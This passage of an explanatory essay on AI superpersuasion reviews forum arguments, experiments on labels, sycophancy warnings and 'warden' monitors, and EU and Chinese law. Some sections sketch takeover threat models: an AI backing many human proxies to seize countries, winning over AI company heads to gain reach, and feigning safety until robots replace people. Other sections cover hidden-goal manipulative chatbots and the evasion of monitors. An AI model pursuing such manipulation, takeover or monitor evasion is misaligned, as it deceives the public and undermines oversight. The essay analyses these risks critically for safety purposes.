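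People can also end the conversation. Closing a laptop is easy, and leaving a chatbot doesn't make the next meeting awkward. Believers in strong persuasion sometimes cite the "AI box" experiments, in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and tried to talk people into releasing it, but the people playing guards knew that they were talking to Yudkowsky and that releasing him would do no serious harm. Real prisoners rarely talk their way out, although prison security is far from perfect. Still, leaving is harder for someone who needs the assistant to do her job or has few people to talk to.

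A model with no money, status or body could get help from people who have them. A commenter under *slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI could persuade someone charismatic to help it. Another imagines an AI, likeable but not necessarily brilliant, that wins the affection of several talented people and encourages them to work together for it. They would trust each other because they all trusted the AI. The same thread mentions images, voice and video as ways to influence people without relying on argument. This idea has weaker support, since video has so far been only slightly more persuasive than text.

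Evolution may have left little room to improve on human persuasion. One commenter expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, because persuading others has long helped humans to have children, whereas being good at mathematics mostly hasn't. But developers can train a model on how well it persuades people, which has already made a small model more persuasive. This works because researchers can ask people for their opinions as soon as a conversation ends. If the goal were to make someone loyal enough to give up a career, each attempt might take a year, and most would fail. Training should therefore improve a model's ability to change opinions in a short conversation much faster than its ability to inspire devotion.

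### A modest edge may be enough

*slightly super persuasion will do* began as an argument between its author and a friend, who held that there is something like an efficient market for power: many people already want it, so nobody can gain it easily. The friend also argued that a society, unlike a hacked computer, pushes back against a new trick.

The author answers that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over countries with only human abilities. An AI could do the same through human proxies, by picking ambitious people, helping them all, and putting more effort into those who made progress. Luck would matter less because an AI can wait for a crisis, as Lenin did for years. AI may also cause a crisis itself by putting many people out of work.

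In this made-up example, an AI gains more from making many attempts than from being a better persuader. Suppose an ambitious politician has a 0.5% chance of taking over his country. An AI that doubled his chance would raise it to only 1%. If the AI instead backed 50 such people in different countries without improving anyone's odds, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 22%. Doubling each person's chance raises that to just under 40%.

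These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices who is behind them. One exposed proxy could ruin the other 49 attempts. A proxy who wins may also stop taking advice, since people who seize power tend to resist sharing it. A few people in history have taken power this way, but that doesn't show that a helper could bring it about on purpose. The author accepts that most people with such ambitions fail.

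A shorter version of the plan targets the heads of AI companies. The author thinks they would be the easiest people to win over, because they already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards things they helped to create. One of them could give an AI access to code that runs almost everywhere and to hundreds of millions of users. The AI's persuasive advantage would have to work on only a few people, but the company's board, security team and other staff would all have to miss what was happening.

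A commenter asked what an AI would do with this power if it still needed humans to run everything. It might end up like a chief executive who imposes his values on everyone else. Another commenter replied that the AI would convince people it was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once it no longer needed anyone. Persuasion would then be one stage of the plan, and the success of the takeover would depend on abilities that persuasion tests don't measure.

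### Predictions by Altman and Musk

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He said this might lead to some very strange outcomes.

The expert comparison supports the first half of the prediction, read narrowly. But persuasion didn't clearly advance ahead of other skills, because models became very good at finding security flaws at about the same time. On a broader reading, where "superhuman" means better than the great charismatic leaders, the prediction hasn't come true yet.

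Altman's own worry has since changed. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, he called chatbot psychosis "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing" and said he worried more that AI models might take over the world by accident. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, he said, it might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

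A model could change its users' opinions too slowly for anyone to notice in a single person. If it moved them by 0.1 points a week on some question, and the changes added up, they would move about 5 points in a year. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting one week's change, researchers would need about 980,000 people in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. No persuasion trial has come near that size. But each week's change might also fade, as most persuasive effects do.

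On 19 October 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. "One-shotted" is a gaming term for losing to a single hit. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that he gave no evidence that such systems exist. Persuasion in a single message is also the form with the least evidence behind it. Conversations persuade better than single messages, and the worst known cases of delusion developed over long exchanges.

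### Getting to an audience

A persuasive model has no effect unless people listen to it, so its impact depends partly on how society responds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides social defences into three kinds according to when they act. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For election manipulation, the paper's examples include checking that social media accounts belong to humans, running public awareness campaigns, and rerunning an election in extreme cases. It offers these measures as illustrations and doesn't claim that they would work.

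They want such defences because controlling the models gets harder as training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. This argument applies especially well to persuasion, because a model small enough for a laptop can already match a much larger one after the right training.

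For the president who wants to abolish term limits, avoidance looks the most useful of the three. If platforms require proof that an account belongs to a person, his party can't start a million conversations through fake voters. The party could still advertise a chatbot openly, or use one that voters already have. Rerunning the referendum would be a good remedy in a country with independent courts, but this president may control the courts by the time anyone complains.

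A rival campaign with an equally good model might cancel much of the effect, though the main trials didn't test this. But the rival would have to guess what voters were hearing in private chats, and it couldn't respond at all if its opponent owned the assistant the voter used.

### Do warnings work?

Labelling a chatbot as an AI has almost no effect on how persuasive it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this on 1,500 British adults in July 2026, using 60 policies that earlier work had found fairly easy to argue for. All participants talked to the same chatbot and knew it came from a campaign.

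Opinions moved by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Opinions in that group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much.

The plain label failed because people already knew the information on it. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% even remembered seeing one. The fuller warning gave people new information, and they argued back more. They also thought worse of the campaign and wanted stronger penalties for it, so being open would hurt an honest campaign.

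Even with the warning, the remaining 6.3 points is close to what professional canvassers achieved in the expert comparison, although the studies used different policies. The warning also depends on the campaign handing over its real instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. That could restrain a party that cares about the law, but someone running a stolen model would lie. The warning might also lose its effect once people had seen the same card many times.

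Warnings about flattery have had less effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, but they were about as sure as the others that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

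The title slightly overstates the results. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth having. The confidence interval for the flattery banner's effect on people's belief that they were in the right ran from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03. The experiment therefore found no clear benefit, but it couldn't rule out a useful one.

A flattering chatbot may be harder to resist because it pushes people where they already want to go. Readers could argue against the position named on the campaign card. But to heed a banner about flattery, people have to doubt themselves, and they may assume it applies to somebody else.

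Shoppers also struggled to spot persuasion when warned about it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored products. Even when people were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of these was labelled "Sponsored", only 35.1% correctly identified what it had promoted. After the researchers explained the experiment, most people still kept the book they had chosen. That could mean the influence had lasted, or that they just liked the book.

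### An adviser on the user's side

Another model could watch the conversation and tell the user when something looks wrong. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, call this model a warden. It sends the user private advice but can't block anything. They tested it on 120 people who made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to pitch to a board, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate.

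People did what the manipulative AI wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden helped most with investments, where it cut the manipulator's success rate by 45 percentage points. In hiring, the cut was only 19 points and could be due to chance. Knowing each person's personality and experience didn't reliably help the manipulator, which is more evidence against the importance of personalisation.

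The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging because the worry about superpersuasion is that nobody will have a defender as capable as the attacker. In simulations with AI models as the targets, wardens much less capable than the manipulator still cut its success rate by 21 points on average. Detecting manipulation may be easier than resisting it, particularly for a model that isn't making the decision.

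False alarms are the warden's main drawback. When the AI was honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision. If 10 of every 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the warden would prevent 3 to 4 bad decisions and cause about 85. Assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, it does more good than harm only when at least about one in five conversations is manipulative.

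They usually aren't equally harmful. Some people who refused an honest coding assistant's request for a whole folder sensibly sent it only the files it needed. A warden therefore makes more sense for moving a pension or approving a software change than for everyday chat. A leader who relies on an AI assistant would have a clear use for one, provided it came from a different company than the assistant. A manipulator that expected a warden might also learn phrasing that doesn't trigger it.

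### What European law bans

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems altogether, whatever their score on a developer's tests. According to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies when a system meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
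- It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break this rule without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour, since the effect is enough. But the rule's conditions leave a lot out. If the president's model gave voters a stream of accurate facts on one side of the question, that would be hard to call a manipulative technique. If it made false claims because it had run out of true ones, lawyers could argue about whether it was "purposefully" deceptive. The same dispute could arise over a chatbot that supports a user's delusion because training rewarded agreement.

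Proving the third condition is difficult too. An experiment can show that a model changes votes on average, but not which voters would have chosen differently without it. A court would also have to decide whether the end of term limits is a significant harm.

The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and in education, except for medical and safety purposes. This ban wasn't in the European Commission's first proposal and was added later, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines call for assessing case by case whether a system is prohibited.

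An employer therefore can't use a camera to track which arguments make his staff anxious. But the ban doesn't cover a streaming company that reads a woman's pulse from her smartwatch while she watches a thriller at home. The company would only have to tell her that it was reading her emotions. A system that only learned which scenes kept her watching, without labelling her as tense or happy, might not count as emotion recognition at all.

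Since 2 August 2026 the Act has also required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, a disclosure that made no difference in the British experiment. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see that regulation as a better model, but it doesn't govern AI chatbots.

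### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates the relationship between user and chatbot more directly. Five government bodies published rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and the rules took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) mentions emotional dependence among the risks that became more prominent as these services spread.

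Article 19 of China's regulation on AI companions requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). Article 13 requires them to promptly identify risks to a user's safety and respond to emergencies. Providers are liable if they don't comply (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

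The duty to respond to emergencies fits cases in which someone told an AI companion about a plan to kill, and it gives the provider a reason to look for such messages. The experiment on manipulative goodbyes showed that the right to leave protects users less than it seems to.

The rules apply to services that imitate a human relationship. They wouldn't obviously cover a plain assistant that argues for a policy or a feed that picks videos by watch time, and either could reach far more people than a companion app. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security among the rules' aims, along with protecting users. The duties also fall on companies, so they would do little to stop the government itself if it wanted a popular companion to promote its views.

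### What would count as evidence of a ceiling

Most of the disagreement is about things that researchers could measure.

| What to measure | Result that would suggest a ceiling | Result that would suggest room to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models on the same policies | The effect stays near 13 points | The effect keeps rising with each generation |
| Six months of conversations | Later conversations add almost nothing | The effect builds up and lasts |
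| Acts that cost more and more | The AI's lead over humans disappears once people have something to lose | The lead holds for costly acts |
| A year of someone's chat history | It helps no more than a short profile did | It makes the model far more persuasive |
| People with a warning, a warden or a rival persuader | The effect falls close to zero | Better models get past these defences |

The first row needs careful reading because the scale itself limits how far scores can rise. Someone who starts at 60 out of 100 can't move up by more than 40 points, however good the argument is. If scores stop rising, researchers should test harder topics or choices that demand more of participants before concluding that models have stopped improving.

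Evidence on the third row would be the most informative about drastic action, and the harmless security-rule test for employees could provide some of it. If the best models did no better on that test than a competent human con artist, the higher steps of the ladder would look much less likely. That result wouldn't rule out level 4a, because a model could approach it by holding more conversations without becoming more persuasive in each one.
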